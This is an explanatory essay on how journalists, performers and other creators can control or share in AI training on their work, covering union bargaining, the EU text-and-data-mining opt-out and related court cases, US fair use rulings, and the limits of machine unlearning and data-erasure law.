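Shah (2026) reported on 24 November, in *Reuters Sells Its Stories to AI Companies*, that nearly 300 Reuters journalists in the United States had authorised a strike after more than a year of bargaining. Their AI demands are a share of licensing money, higher severance for layoffs caused by AI, and human oversight of AI output. Reuters has deals with Microsoft and Meta. Its revenue rose 12% in the latest quarter to $232 million, and Shah quotes the journalism institute Poynter as attributing the rise largely to AI licensing.

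That is an increase of about $25 million. If all of it came from AI and Reuters shared 25%, as *Le Monde* does, the journalists' pool would be about $6.2 million for the quarter. If that were split among 2,500 people across its worldwide newsroom, each would get about $2,500. Reuters could hardly argue, as the studios did to the screenwriters, that AI licensing is not yet a real source of income.

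At *The New York Times*, the union wants a share of licensing revenue, disclosure when a story uses AI, and the right to remove a byline if AI was used without the reporter's knowledge. Isaac Aronow, a member of its bargaining committee, told CJR that management struck out or altered most of the union's AI proposals in April 2026. A union newsletter described management's position on licensing as "they don’t want to give us any money for it", according to NewsGuild. The *Times* did offer not to make digital replicas of reporters' voices, images or likenesses without their consent. Studios and record labels have taken much the same position, agreeing to require consent for replicas but resisting any payment for training.

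### Why publishers want to decide alone

Publishers mainly argue that the technology is changing too fast for a multiyear contract. Tyson Evans, the chief product and brand officer of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, told CJR that "it's just too soon to know exactly where these tools will end up". The *Times* already prohibits generative AI in its newsroom without human guidance and review, but its managers are reluctant to put that rule in the contract because they want flexibility.

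This argument is fairly strong against a list of forbidden tools, which would soon be out of date, but weaker against a duty to give notice and bargain. Politico's clause named no technology, and it applied without difficulty to two products that did not exist when the parties signed it. The duty does delay publishers, and sixty days is a long time for a company that believes it is competing with Google and OpenAI. Axel Springer's chief executive, Mathias Döpfner, has told staff that companies that fail to use AI extensively will disappear.

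On the unions' side, Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor at New York University, warned in CJR that contracts without a say over AI could quickly become the standard. Unions also want a publisher's own rules in the contract because management can rewrite a policy whenever it likes, or decide, as Politico did, that its standards do not apply to a particular product. The PEN Guild could take its complaint to an arbitrator only because of its contract.

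The NewsGuild's president, Jon Schleuss, also makes a commercial argument, that publishers should not "lean into the very unpopular thing" when they could focus on human reporting (Tameez, 2026, *How the U.S.'s biggest news union is fighting an AI onslaught*). This might persuade a publisher to use less AI in its own pages, but it does not give it a reason to share licensing income, since readers rarely see the licences.

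On licensing, publishers have arguments beyond flexibility. They own the articles and pay to produce them, including the many that never earn anything. News agencies have a particularly good case because selling stories to others is their ordinary business. A Reuters reporter does not get an extra payment each time a newspaper prints her story, and Reuters could ask why an AI company should be treated differently from any other customer. Most staff journalists are used to receiving only a salary, so they lack the precedent that screenwriters had in residuals.

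In Reuters Institute's *Like nailing jell-o to a wall*, Tony Winton of the News Media Guild, which represents journalists at the Associated Press, replies that journalists take a job to produce articles for one outlet and did not sign up to join a "blob of AI that goes on forever". On this argument, their salary did not cover AI training. A newspaper that prints a Reuters story uses it once and needs another story tomorrow, while a model trained on the story keeps what it learned and may help a publisher manage with fewer reporters. I think this is a good reason to bargain over a new price, but it doesn't give journalists a legal right to one. Without a statute like the French one, American unions will have to win it with a strike or the threat of one.

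## Laws that allow training unless the rights holder objects

French law entitles journalists to a share of some AI income, but most European creators have neither a share nor a contract that mentions AI. A copyright directive that the EU adopted in 2019, three years before ChatGPT appeared, largely determines how companies may use their work. Under its opt-out rule, a company may copy works for automated analysis unless the rights holder has objected in a suitable form. Unlike a union contract, this rule applies to companies that have never dealt with a union.

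### Articles 3 and 4 of the EU directive

*Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) defines text and data mining as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to produce information such as patterns and correlations. Examples include a linguist counting words in old newspapers and a company scanning product reviews for complaints. Both normally have to copy the texts first, so the directive makes two exceptions to the owner's control over copying.

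Article 3 covers research organisations and institutions such as libraries and museums when they mine works for scientific research. Rights holders cannot opt out of it or override it by contract. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive*, member states need not compensate rights holders, because lawmakers expected this kind of mining to cause little harm.

Article 4 covers everyone else, including companies that mine for profit. The company must have lawful access to the work and may keep its copies for as long as the mining requires. The exception does not apply if the rights holder has "expressly reserved" the use "in an appropriate manner". For online material, the directive's example is "machine-readable means", according to W3C's *EU act extracts*. The company does not have to pay or notify anyone.

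The power to object belongs to the rights holder, who is often not the creator. If a studio owns a screenplay, the studio, not the screenwriter, can object to training on it. Performers in the EU have their own right over copies of their recorded performances, so a German dubbing actor starts out with the power to object. But if her contract transfers that right to Netflix, as Netflix's standard agreement is meant to do, Netflix decides whether other companies may train on her recordings.

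The directive does not mention generative AI, and critics argue that lawmakers had in mind software that analyses works, not software that produces competing ones. The strongest evidence against this view is the EU's AI Act of 2024, which requires model developers to respect Article 4 reservations. That requirement would make little sense if Article 4 did not cover training, and Managing IP's *AI chatbots and copyright* describes it as an implicit endorsement of this reading. Courts have also read the definition of text and data mining broadly. According to Mondaq's *AI and the redefinition of law in code*, the Budapest Court of Appeal has applied it to large-scale web scraping and indexing.

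### Kneschke v LAION

Robert Kneschke, a German photographer, found one of his pictures in a dataset from LAION, a non-profit organisation in Hamburg. The dataset contained about 5.85 billion links to online images, each with a caption. LAION built it by downloading the images and using software to check that each caption matched its image. Kneschke's picture came from the website of a stock-photo agency whose terms prohibited automated programs.

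In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION under the research exception. It counted building the dataset as scientific research because LAION gave the dataset away, even though companies could use it to train commercial models. The law firm REVERA notes that the court left open whether Article 4 applied. But the judges suggested that a sentence in ordinary English might count as machine-readable, because modern AI can understand it.

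The appeal court in Hamburg dismissed Kneschke's appeal in December 2025 and held that Article 4 also covered the copying, a question the lower court had left open. The agency's terms did not count as a reservation because Kneschke had not shown that software in 2021, when LAION made its copy, could read such terms and act on them. The court allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

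This reading of "machine-readable" makes sense, but it means that the same sentence on a website could have no effect against copying in 2021 and be effective against copying in 2026, and the owner can only find out by suing. A careful owner would instead use robots.txt, a small file used to ask crawlers (programs that download web pages automatically) to stay out of all or part of a website.

### GEMA v OpenAI and Like Company v Google

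The collecting society GEMA sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT had reproduced much of them in response to simple requests. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled largely for GEMA. It reasoned that the model's weights contained the lyrics and that this was legally a copy, even though the weights are only numbers.

The court accepted that Article 4 can cover the copies a developer makes to assemble and analyse a dataset. But it held that the exception does not cover a copy that remains in the model, because the analysis does not need it and it interferes with the owner's ability to sell the work. It also held OpenAI, not the users who typed the requests, responsible for the lyrics in the answers. The ruling was open to appeal. If other courts follow it, an owner whose work a model has memorised could object without having reserved any rights. That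 would mostly help the owners of famous works that appear many times in the training data.

*Like Company v Google* is the first case on generative AI to reach the EU Court of Justice. The Hungarian publisher Like Company claims that Google infringed its rights by training Gemini on its articles and by using them in the chatbot's answers. A Hungarian court referred the case in April 2025, and the hearing took place in March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave the judges a non-binding opinion on how to rule. They had not given judgment by early December.

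Advocate General Szpunar thought the court should not answer the questions about training. He found no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on these articles (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). He also reasoned that the publisher's right covers only "online use" of a press article, and that training is not such a use. For completeness, he added that Article 4 generally permits training on protected works. He warned that some of his views on these hypothetical questions were provisional (Szpunar, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026).

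Szpunar's conditions are the more useful part of his opinion for creators. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EuGH-Gutachten* that a developer may not take works from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites, or break through technical barriers. Szpunar accepted robots.txt as a valid way to reserve rights. He thought a site's written terms could also be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret them, which is close to the Hamburg appeal court's view.

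Szpunar was stricter about chatbots that fetch an article while answering a question. In his view, this can infringe the publisher's right if the chatbot gets around a paywall, or if the answer follows the article's wording so closely that the reader no longer needs the article. The publisher's example looks weak on the second condition. When a user asked about a singer's plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton, Gemini described a 25-metre pool that the article never mentioned. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, reports that Szpunar also rejected Google's argument that publishers of free articles implicitly permit chatbots to reuse them. If the judges agree with him, publishers that don't object will have allowed training on their articles but not close copying of them in answers.

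### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act requires a company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to have a policy for finding and respecting Article 4 reservations, and to publish a summary of the content it used for training. These duties began in August 2025, but developers of models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Recital 106, an explanatory passage in the Act, applies the copyright duty wherever the training takes place, so that developers can't gain an advantage by training in a country with looser rules.

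The copyright chapter of the Commission's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how a developer can comply. Signatories promise to follow robots.txt, not to break through paywalls, and to keep their crawlers off websites that courts or public authorities have identified as persistent commercial infringers. They must also try to prevent their models from reproducing protected works in infringing ways, and give rights holders a contact for complaints. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety. A company that does not sign must still meet the duties in the Act, but can show this in another way.

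Szpunar pointed to the training summary when he considered how rights holders could check whether developers respect their objections. The summary will not help most of them much. In its template, the Commission asks a large developer to list the top 10% of the web domains it scraped, measured by how much content it took. A developer that scraped ten million domains would leave out nine million, most of them small sites. The list also doesn't identify individual works, so an owner may learn that a developer scraped a large website but not whether it took her article from that site.

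### Whether anyone uses the signals, and whether they work

Many large publishers have objected. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined 14,000 websites that supply widely used training datasets. In about a year, the sites had closed off roughly 5% of all the text in C4, a large dataset built from web pages, and more than 28% of the text from its most important sources. BuzzStream, which makes software for publicity campaigns, later surveyed 100 leading news sites in Britain and the United States and found that 79% blocked at least one training crawler. These sites have staff who follow AI policy, while many individual creators do not run a website.

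Evidence on compliance is weaker, partly because it often comes from companies that sell protection against crawlers. TollBit, which helps publishers charge for access, found that about 13% of AI bots' requests ignored robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3% two quarters earlier. *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) gives newer figures from ScalePost, which tracked more than 50 publisher properties. Crawlers from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made about a billion requests in 30 days, and only 0.15% were for robots.txt.

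The 0.15% figure is weak evidence against the companies, although it looks bad. It amounts to about 1.5 million requests for the file, or roughly 1,000 a day for each property if there were 50. Under the technical standard for robots.txt, a crawler can normally reuse its saved copy for up to a day, so 1,000 daily requests should be plenty. The figure also does not measure how often the crawlers took pages that the file disallowed.

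Until recently, a publisher that wanted to refuse training had to list each company's crawler separately. On 30 October 2026, Kevin Kelley of Anthropic proposed a single entry in robots.txt that would apply to every participating company. Kelley submitted the draft, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. OpenAI calls the effort voluntary and promises support in the coming months (*Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*). Anthropic has started to introduce the entry, and Google plans to follow in 2027. Meta has made no commitment.

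Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, explains that a general rule telling all crawlers to stay away does not count as a refusal under the new entry, so publishers who already have such a rule must still add a line about training. The entry also doesn't cover chatbots that fetch pages to answer questions. Microsoft is adding a separate control for this, but warns that publishers who block that use may become less visible in its AI products.

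The main weakness of robots.txt for creators is that it covers a website rather than a work. Paul Bannister of Raptive, an advertising company for online publishers, told Digiday that the new entry was "window dressing", because the AI companies had not promised to stop buying material from other scrapers or using archives such as Common Crawl. A studio's robots.txt file also has no effect on sites where users upload copies of its work. In November 2024 Alex Reisner reported in The Atlantic that AI companies had trained models on subtitles from more than 53,000 films and 85,000 television episodes, taken from one such site.

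Blocking crawlers at the network level is more effective because it does not depend on their cooperation. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of websites, began blocking known AI crawlers by default for new customers. The company's decision reversed the legal default for those sites, but it protects only the copies of a work hosted there.

### Britain's consultation

Britain left the EU without adopting the 2019 directive. Its own mining exception covers only non-commercial research, so a company training a commercial model there may need licences. In December 2024 the government proposed an opt-out similar to Article 4, with rules requiring developers to be more open about their data. It asked the public to compare this with three other options and received about 11,500 responses. Those who used the online survey chose as follows.

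| Option | Support |
|---|---|
| Require a licence in all cases | 88% |
| Leave the law as it is | 7% |
| Allow training with an opt-out (the government's preference) | 3% |
| Allow training with no opt-out | 0.5% |

People who answer consultations are not a random sample, and creators' organisations had campaigned hard. A large AI developer and a single illustrator also count as one response each. The responses are still good evidence that the opt-out did not reassure the people it was meant to reassure. In its report of March 2026, the government dropped the opt-out as its preferred option and did not choose another, so the existing law remains in place.

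Britain's rules on training may matter less than rights holders or AI developers hoped, because developers can train elsewhere. Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over its image model but dropped its claim about training because it could not prove that the training took place in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court ruled that a model that does not store copies of its training images is not itself an infringing copy. If that ruling stands, a company could train such a model abroad and offer it in Britain without a licence.

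### Fair use in the United States

American law gives copyright owners no formal way to object to training. An owner must sue, and the court decides whether the training was fair use. It considers, among other things, how different the new use is from the original and how much it harms the market for the work.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training Claude on books was fair use because it was "exceedingly transformative". He also ruled that scanning books Anthropic had bought was fair use, but that downloading more than seven million pirated books to build a permanent library was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims, or about $3,100 for each of roughly 482,000 books.

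Statutory damages explain the size of the settlement. A court can normally award between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 482,000 books, the minimum award would have been about $360 million and the maximum about $72 billion. The settlement covered only books whose owners had registered them with the Copyright Office in time, a small part of the seven million files. It compensated owners for the pirated copies and did not require Anthropic to license books it trains on in future.

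Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but for a different reason. He thought training without permission would often be illegal, because a model can flood the market with works that compete with the originals. The 13 authors who sued lost because they had not produced evidence of such harm. A studio with good sales data might do better under his approach, but probably not under Alsup's. Alsup compared the complaint about competing works to a complaint that schools teach children to write.

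The appeal courts have not yet settled the disagreement. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the Third Circuit ruled against Ross Intelligence, a defunct start-up that used material from the legal database Westlaw to build a competing research tool. The judges stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, but lawyers expect rights holders to rely on the ruling's reasoning. Constantin (2026), in *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight*, reports that the federal government sided with the developers in September, when the Justice Department told a New York court that training is fair use and a matter of national security.

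### The case for an opt-out

Supporters of an opt-out argue that no developer could find and ask every rights holder. LAION's dataset refers to 5.85 billion images. If identifying an owner and getting an answer cost only one cent per image, the total would be €58.5 million, before any payment to the owners. A non-profit could not pay that, and a single enquiry actually costs far more than a cent. Many owners have died or cannot be traced, so an opt-in rule would exclude their works from the training data even though nobody objects to their use.

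Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, adds that countries with restrictive rules may miss the chance to build models that understand their own language and culture. He regards the EU's opt-out as a compromise that gives up some economic growth to leave rights holders in control, and notes that copyright still applies to what a model produces. He also argues that an opt-out needs standardised, machine-readable reservations of rights to work. Meta, which funded the research, has so far not promised to support signals of this kind.

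Competition is perhaps the best argument for these laws. Google can afford to license a film library, but a start-up usually can't. *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, written by a group of legal scholars, warns that Europe could end up with a licensing economy in which multinationals sell AI as a service and questions of creators' consent and pay are still unsolved. The musicians' experience supports the second part of that warning, since Universal and Warner have licensed recordings without telling the session players which ones.

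Critics reply that an opt-out shifts the work of arranging permission to creators, who must learn about the rule, find the right signal and update it when the signal changes. A developer could spread the expense of that work over millions of customers, but an illustrator cannot. Bersh's *An Exceptional Formality Under Berne* makes a legal objection. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, forbids countries to make protection depend on a formality, and Bersh argues that having to reserve one's rights is in effect a formality. Defenders can answer that the treaty also permits limited exceptions, and Szpunar concluded that Article 4 passes the treaty's test for them.

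The competition argument also weakens once large owners opt out. If *Le Monde* refuses training by default and then sells a licence to OpenAI, a start-up still has to pay for the newspaper or do without it. An opt-out therefore gives small developers free access mainly to works whose owners didn't object, including some who never knew they could. Collective licences could give small developers legal access to more valuable works at a predictable price, at least in fields such as music where collecting societies already hold the rights.

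### One script on a fan site

Suppose Rosa writes a television episode for a studio that has signed the Writers Guild's contract. The studio owns the script. A fan posts a copy on a fan site, where an AI developer's crawler finds it.

| | The studio | Rosa | The fan site's owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rule | Can reserve its rights, but not through the fan site's robots.txt | Cannot object unless she kept rights in the script | Can ask crawlers to stay out |
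| US law | Can sue, and may lose on fair use | Cannot sue unless she kept rights in the script | Can ask crawlers to stay out |
| Writers' contract | Owes the guild notice only if it licenses the script | Has no veto | Has not signed it |

The EU rule gives the fan the most control, though the fan has the least interest in using it. The fan can block most major crawlers by editing one file. The studio could publish a declaration on its own website reserving the rights in all its scripts, as Sony Music did for its recordings in 2024, and argue that this covers copies anywhere. But a crawler on the fan site would not find the declaration or identify the script as the studio's, so a court might decide that the reservation is not machine-readable.

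The studio could argue instead that the developer never had lawful access, because the fan had no right to post the script. Under Szpunar's approach the developer must avoid obviously illegal sources, but a site full of episode guides with one leaked script might not look obviously illegal. The studio's most practical option is to make the fan remove the script. That would keep later crawlers from copying it, but would not affect copies developers had already made.

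In the United States, the studio could argue that the script was a pirated copy, like the books in Anthropic's library. Alsup's ruling would help the studio if the developer kept the script in a permanent collection. Chhabria was more willing to judge a download by its eventual use in training. Either way, the fan's robots.txt would have little legal effect. In a lawsuit by the publisher Ziff Davis against OpenAI, Judge Sidney Stein ruled that ignoring such a file is not the same as breaking a digital lock.

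The writers' contract does nothing here because the studio has licensed nothing, so the guild can only ask the studio to sue.

### How the legal default affects bargaining

A union can bargain for a share of licensing income only if developers have a reason to buy licences. Suppose a developer would pay $40 million for a studio's library if it needed permission to train on it, but only $4 million for clean, well-organised files if it could lawfully train on copies from elsewhere. At 1.2%, one of the rates in the screenwriters' contract, the writers' share would fall from $480,000 to $48,000. With less money at stake, studios have less reason to resist sharing it and unions have less reason to strike for a share.

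An opt-out rule falls between these cases, because owners who object can then sell licenses. Unions in Europe could ask employers to promise to reserve their rights and not to lift the reservation without the union's consent. This would cost an employer little if it did not plan to license its work. The promise would also be lawful, because the directive protects only the research exception from being overridden by contract. But a university could still mine a film for research if it had lawful access, whatever the union and the producer had agreed.

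A union contract can forbid training that copyright law allows. The advertisers' promise not to train on performers' work without SAG-AFTRA's consent would bind them even if every American court decided that training was fair use. The union won that promise through its power over who works on commercials, which does not depend on copyright. Performers still need the law to stop developers that have not signed such a contract.

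An opt-out also gives owners little bargaining power if using it would do them too much harm. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counts 34 assumptions about the market in Szpunar's opinion, 18 of them without a source. The central assumption is that publishers can bargain with companies such as Google, and he notes that no competition authority has found this. A news site that depends on Google or Microsoft for its readers may leave its articles open to their chatbots for fear of losing those readers, much as an actor may sign a scanning form on her first day for fear of losing the job.

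## Withdrawing consent after a model has been trained

A website owner who edits robots.txt can keep crawlers out from then on, but the edit doesn't change models already trained on the site's content. A performer who agrees to training and then changes her mind has a similar problem. How much she can take back depends mostly on what the company has already built from her work.

### Replicas and general models

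Suppose Dana, the voice actor who played a robot in an animated series, withdraws all her permissions. The producer has a replica of the robot voice, and a software company has trained a general speech model on recordings of her and 1,999 other people.

Withdrawing consent is easier for a voice replica. The replica is often a separate file, or a stored voice setting that a general model loads to sound like the performer. Once the producer deletes every copy, it can't use the replica to make new lines. SAG-AFTRA's advertising contract already requires deletion, with a written certificate, after the permitted period ends.

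No separate part of the general model holds what it learned from Dana's recordings. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) explains that each adjustment during training starts from the weights left by earlier ones. Dana's recordings therefore affect every later adjustment. The researchers knew of no efficient way to measure how a single example had changed the weights of a large network, so nobody can simply subtract its effect.

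Deleting the replica may also achieve less than Dana expects. According to *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (2025), recent speech models can copy a voice from a three-second sample. A user with a clip from the series could make such a model sound like her, even if its developer had never trained it on her recordings.

### Deleting, stopping and filtering

The software company's easiest option is to delete Dana's source recordings, which keeps them out of future training runs but doesn't change the model it already has. The company could also stop generating speech. This would mean switching off one voice in the case of the replica, but withdrawing a whole product in the case of the general model, which no company is likely to do for one performer.

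As a compromise, the company can keep the model but filter certain requests or results, for example by refusing uploaded clips that resemble Dana. *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (Lee, Shin and Lee, 2026) presents a more refined filter, which alters the model's internal signals while it is producing speech so that the speech keeps its rhythm and emotion but no longer sounds like a chosen person. This method needs no retraining and also worked for speakers who were not in the training data, so it deals with the problem of the three-second clip.

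To block Dana's voice, though, the company presumably has to keep something that identifies it, so she can't ask the company to delete everything it has on her. A filter is also little use if the company has published the model's weights.

If Dana withdrew because she objects to clones of her voice, a filter that works gives her nearly everything she wanted. But if she objects to having helped build a product that replaces voice actors, the filter barely helps, because the model keeps whatever it learned from her about speech in general.

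### Retraining in shards

The surest way to remove Dana's recordings is to train the model again without them. That is very expensive for a large model, so Bourtoule and colleagues looked for a way to retrain only part of it. Under their strict standard, the result must be a model that the company could equally have produced without ever using the data.

Their method, called SISA, requires preparation before training starts. The company divides its data into shards and trains a separate model on each. When a user makes a request, all the models answer, and the software combines their answers by a vote or an average. Dana's recordings are in only one shard, so if she withdraws, the company retrains only that model. It can save more time by adding each shard's data in slices and storing the weights before each new slice. It then restarts from the last weights it stored before adding her recordings.

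With 20 equal shards, one withdrawal means retraining on 5% of the data. If the company also divides each shard into 50 slices, the average restart takes about two-thirds of the work for that shard, or about 3.4% of the work of full retraining.

The saving shrinks quickly as more people withdraw. If withdrawals fall at random, each has a 0.95 probability of missing a given shard, so the probability that thirty withdrawals all miss it is 0.95^30, or about 0.215. The company must therefore retrain about 78.5% of its shards on average.

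| Withdrawals handled together | Average share of shards to retrain | Shards out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1 |
| 8 | 34% | 6.7 |
| 30 | 79% | 15.7 |
| 60 | 95% | 19.1 |

Handling the thirty withdrawals one at a time would be worse, since thirty retrainings at 5% each would cost one and a half times as much as training the whole model. A company therefore has a good reason to process withdrawals in batches, perhaps once a year. Until then, it keeps using the recordings of everyone in the queue.

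In experiments on a set of shopping records, the method handled eight withdrawals 4.63 times as fast as full retraining and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, it handled 39 withdrawals only 1.36 times as fast, and accuracy fell by more than 19 points because each model had seen too few examples of each category. Starting from a model already trained on public data reduced the loss of accuracy considerably, but that doesn't help people whose work is in the public data.

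These systems sorted things into categories. A company that used the method for a large speech or language model would have to train 20 weaker models and run all of them for each request. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) still developed the idea on convolutional networks, an older type of image model.

Bourtoule and colleagues suggest grouping the data that people are most likely to withdraw. If a developer put all of a union's recordings in one shard, thirty withdrawals would mean retraining one shard instead of about sixteen. The developer could also group recordings by licence expiry date. A union would have to negotiate these groupings before training begins, because a developer can't divide up a model it has already trained on everything at once.

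### Unlearning in large models

Many researchers have recently tried to alter the finished model instead of retraining it. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to increase the model's error on the material it is supposed to forget. Other methods are also designed to keep the error low on everything else. Researchers call this approximate unlearning because the result isn't guaranteed to match a retrained model.

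Researchers often test unlearning on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors. They teach a model the answers, apply the unlearning method to some of the authors, and question the model again. *BLADE* (2026) removed 1% of this material from a model with about three billion weights, small by current standards. Another AI model graded how much of the removed information still appeared in the answers, from 0 for none to 2 for the worst leaks. Gradient ascent averaged 1.3, while the paper's own method averaged 0.01. The paper's method also scored 1.85 out of 2 on the material the model was meant to keep, where higher is better.

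*KUDA* (2026) is more optimistic still. It reports complete removal with almost no loss of ability, in tests on copyrighted text and hazardous knowledge as well as personal information. On TOFU, its method even scored better at forgetting than a model trained without the material. The aim is to match that model, so beating it is an odd kind of success. A model that is unusually bad at questions about an author may have learned to avoid the subject while the knowledge is still in its weights.

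One way to check whether a model has forgotten the removed material is to train it a little more on that material and see how fast the knowledge comes back. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), the knowledge came back rapidly in a Llama 2 model after unlearning with three common methods. The paper's own method resisted relearning better, but not as well as full retraining. The method in *BLADE* also did worse after a single further pass over the removed data, as did the runner-up. A developer might cause the same problem by unlearning a leaked script and then scraping another copy of it from the web for a later round of training.

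Unlearning can also damage the rest of the model. *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* (2026) tested several methods on models that answer questions about images. After unlearning with a method called DPO, the model correctly answered 71% of the simple questions it was meant to retain, but also 42% of the questions it was meant to forget. More aggressive methods erased more but sharply reduced the knowledge the model was meant to keep. Unlearning affected questions that needed several steps of reasoning differently from simple ones, which the paper took as a sign that unlearning harms reasoning. In the worst cases, according to *Learning What to Forget* (2026), a model collapses into repetitive text.

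A developer may not notice milder damage. *PreUnlearn* (2026) warns that scores on standard tests can stay high after unlearning has corrupted knowledge of related and even distant subjects. If a developer removed a screenplay about a lighthouse, for example, the model might get worse at answering harmless questions about lighthouses. *RA²* (2026) proposes measuring this damage by comparing how well a model handles harmless questions in general with how well it handles harmless questions close to the removed subject.

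The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) stresses how hard it is to know whether a model has forgotten something. This is harder to know for most creators' work than for the invented authors used in tests. Researchers can test whether a model has forgotten an invented author because it could answer questions about that author beforehand. But one day of Dana's recordings, among those of 2,000 people, may leave nothing in the model to ask about. The model would probably behave the same before and after her recordings were supposedly removed, so a company that had done nothing would pass the test.

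### The European right to erasure

Under the GDPR, a person can withdraw consent at any time and, if the company has no other legal ground for using her data, ask the company to erase it. Withdrawal doesn't make the earlier use unlawful. These rights cover personal data, such as a recording of Dana's voice. Most of a screenplay isn't information about its writer, so a writer would have much less use for these rights.

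A company clearly has to look for Dana's recordings in its files. Whether it has to do anything about the weights depends on whether they still contain her personal data. According to Opinion 28/2024 of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national regulators, a model counts as anonymous only if the chance that somebody could extract a person's data from it, directly or by asking it questions, is insignificant. If a model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, even if the developer broke the law by training it on that data.

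This test roughly follows the line between replicas and general models. A replica of Dana's voice is plainly about her, while a model that learned a little about pronunciation from her probably isn't. A general model that can imitate her from a short clip is harder to classify. Dana could say that the model reproduces her voice, and the company could answer that the voice came from the user's clip and not from the weights.

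If a company has used personal data unlawfully, regulators can do more. The EDPB lists fines, a temporary limit on using the data, and erasure of part of the dataset. Where that is not possible, a regulator may order the company to erase the whole dataset or the model. The regulator must consider whether the order is proportionate, including how serious the breach was, how much data it involved and whether the company could retrain instead. One performer is therefore unlikely to get a large model deleted. The German dubbing actors who complained to Berlin's data-protection authority would have a better chance as a group, if they could show that Netflix had trained on their voices without a legal ground.

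Companies do not always handle even ordinary deletion requests well. For the EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), 32 authorities examined how 764 organisations delete personal data. The law firm Reed Smith concluded in *EDPB report on the right to erasure* that many were falling short. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many of the big technology companies, prefers to raise problems before a product starts using people's data, according to its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026). That makes sense because little can be done afterwards, but the companies take part voluntarily.

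The law may also become less favourable. *AI*, an article by the privacy campaign group noyb, describes a leaked proposal from Ireland's EU Council presidency that would put AI companies' commercial interests ahead of people's data rights. noyb campaigns against such changes, and the proposal is still far from becoming law.

### American orders to delete models

The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, has made companies delete models as part of settlements. The law firm Mintz (2024) traces the practice to the Cambridge Analytica case, in which the agency ordered the deletion of any algorithms that originated "in whole or in part" from data taken unlawfully from Facebook users.

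The case of Everalbum, a photo app, is closer to a performer's situation. The FTC alleged in 2021 that the company had switched on face recognition for most users without asking, and had kept photos it had promised to delete when users closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos and the models it had developed with users' photos. Mintz reports that Everalbum had ninety days to delete the models and later confirmed that it had done so. CyberScoop counted five cases of this kind by the time of the FTC's settlements with Amazon. One of those settlements covered algorithms built from Ring security-camera videos.

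The words "in whole or in part" are much stricter than the European test of proportionality. Read literally, they would require a company to delete a general model because of a few unlawful photos. But the companies in these cases had mostly built specialised models from their own users' data, so deletion was possible, though drastic. The orders also depended on deception or another breach of the law. If Dana gave valid consent and then changed her mind, the company did not obtain her recordings unlawfully.

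The FTC now seems less willing to use this remedy. In March 2026 it settled with the dating site OkCupid, which it had accused of giving nearly three million users' photos to an unrelated company. The settlement forbids OkCupid to misrepresent its privacy practices but doesn't require anyone to delete anything. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that Commissioner Mark Meador said the same day that people view deleting data and algorithms as among "the more extreme measures", though he added that all options remained available.

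The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reports that the face-recognition company certified in April that it had deleted the photos, and told a member of Congress that it had also deleted the models it trained on them. This was nearly twelve years after it received the photos, and Clarifai did not say how long it had used the models. Copyright settlements may cover only the copied files. Anthropic's agreement over pirated books required it to destroy the pirated copies, but not its models.

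### What a contract can offer instead

The law gives Dana little recourse once a model has been lawfully trained, so she would need to rely on her contract. Few developers would promise to retrain a large model whenever someone asks, but they could agree to several cheaper terms.

A fixed term gives a performer a date on which she can refuse or ask for more money, as in the three-year training licence that Replica Studios offered. The contract has to specify what stops on that date. If only new training stops, the company can go on selling the old model for as long as people buy it. The term protects her more if the company must also stop using any model trained on her recordings. This need not cost the company much if it expects to replace its model within three years anyway, because it can leave the expired recordings out of the replacement.

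Dana can withdraw at any time if the contract excludes her recordings from the next version, but the exclusion only takes effect when that version is released. If the company releases a new model every eighteen months, she may wait that long, and customers may keep using the old version afterwards. The clause also needs to cover indirect use of her recordings. A new model that continues from the old weights keeps what the old one learned from her. Developers can also train a new model on the old one's output, much as Universal and Sony accuse Suno of training indirectly on unlicensed music. A useful clause would require the company to start from weights that never depended on her recordings.

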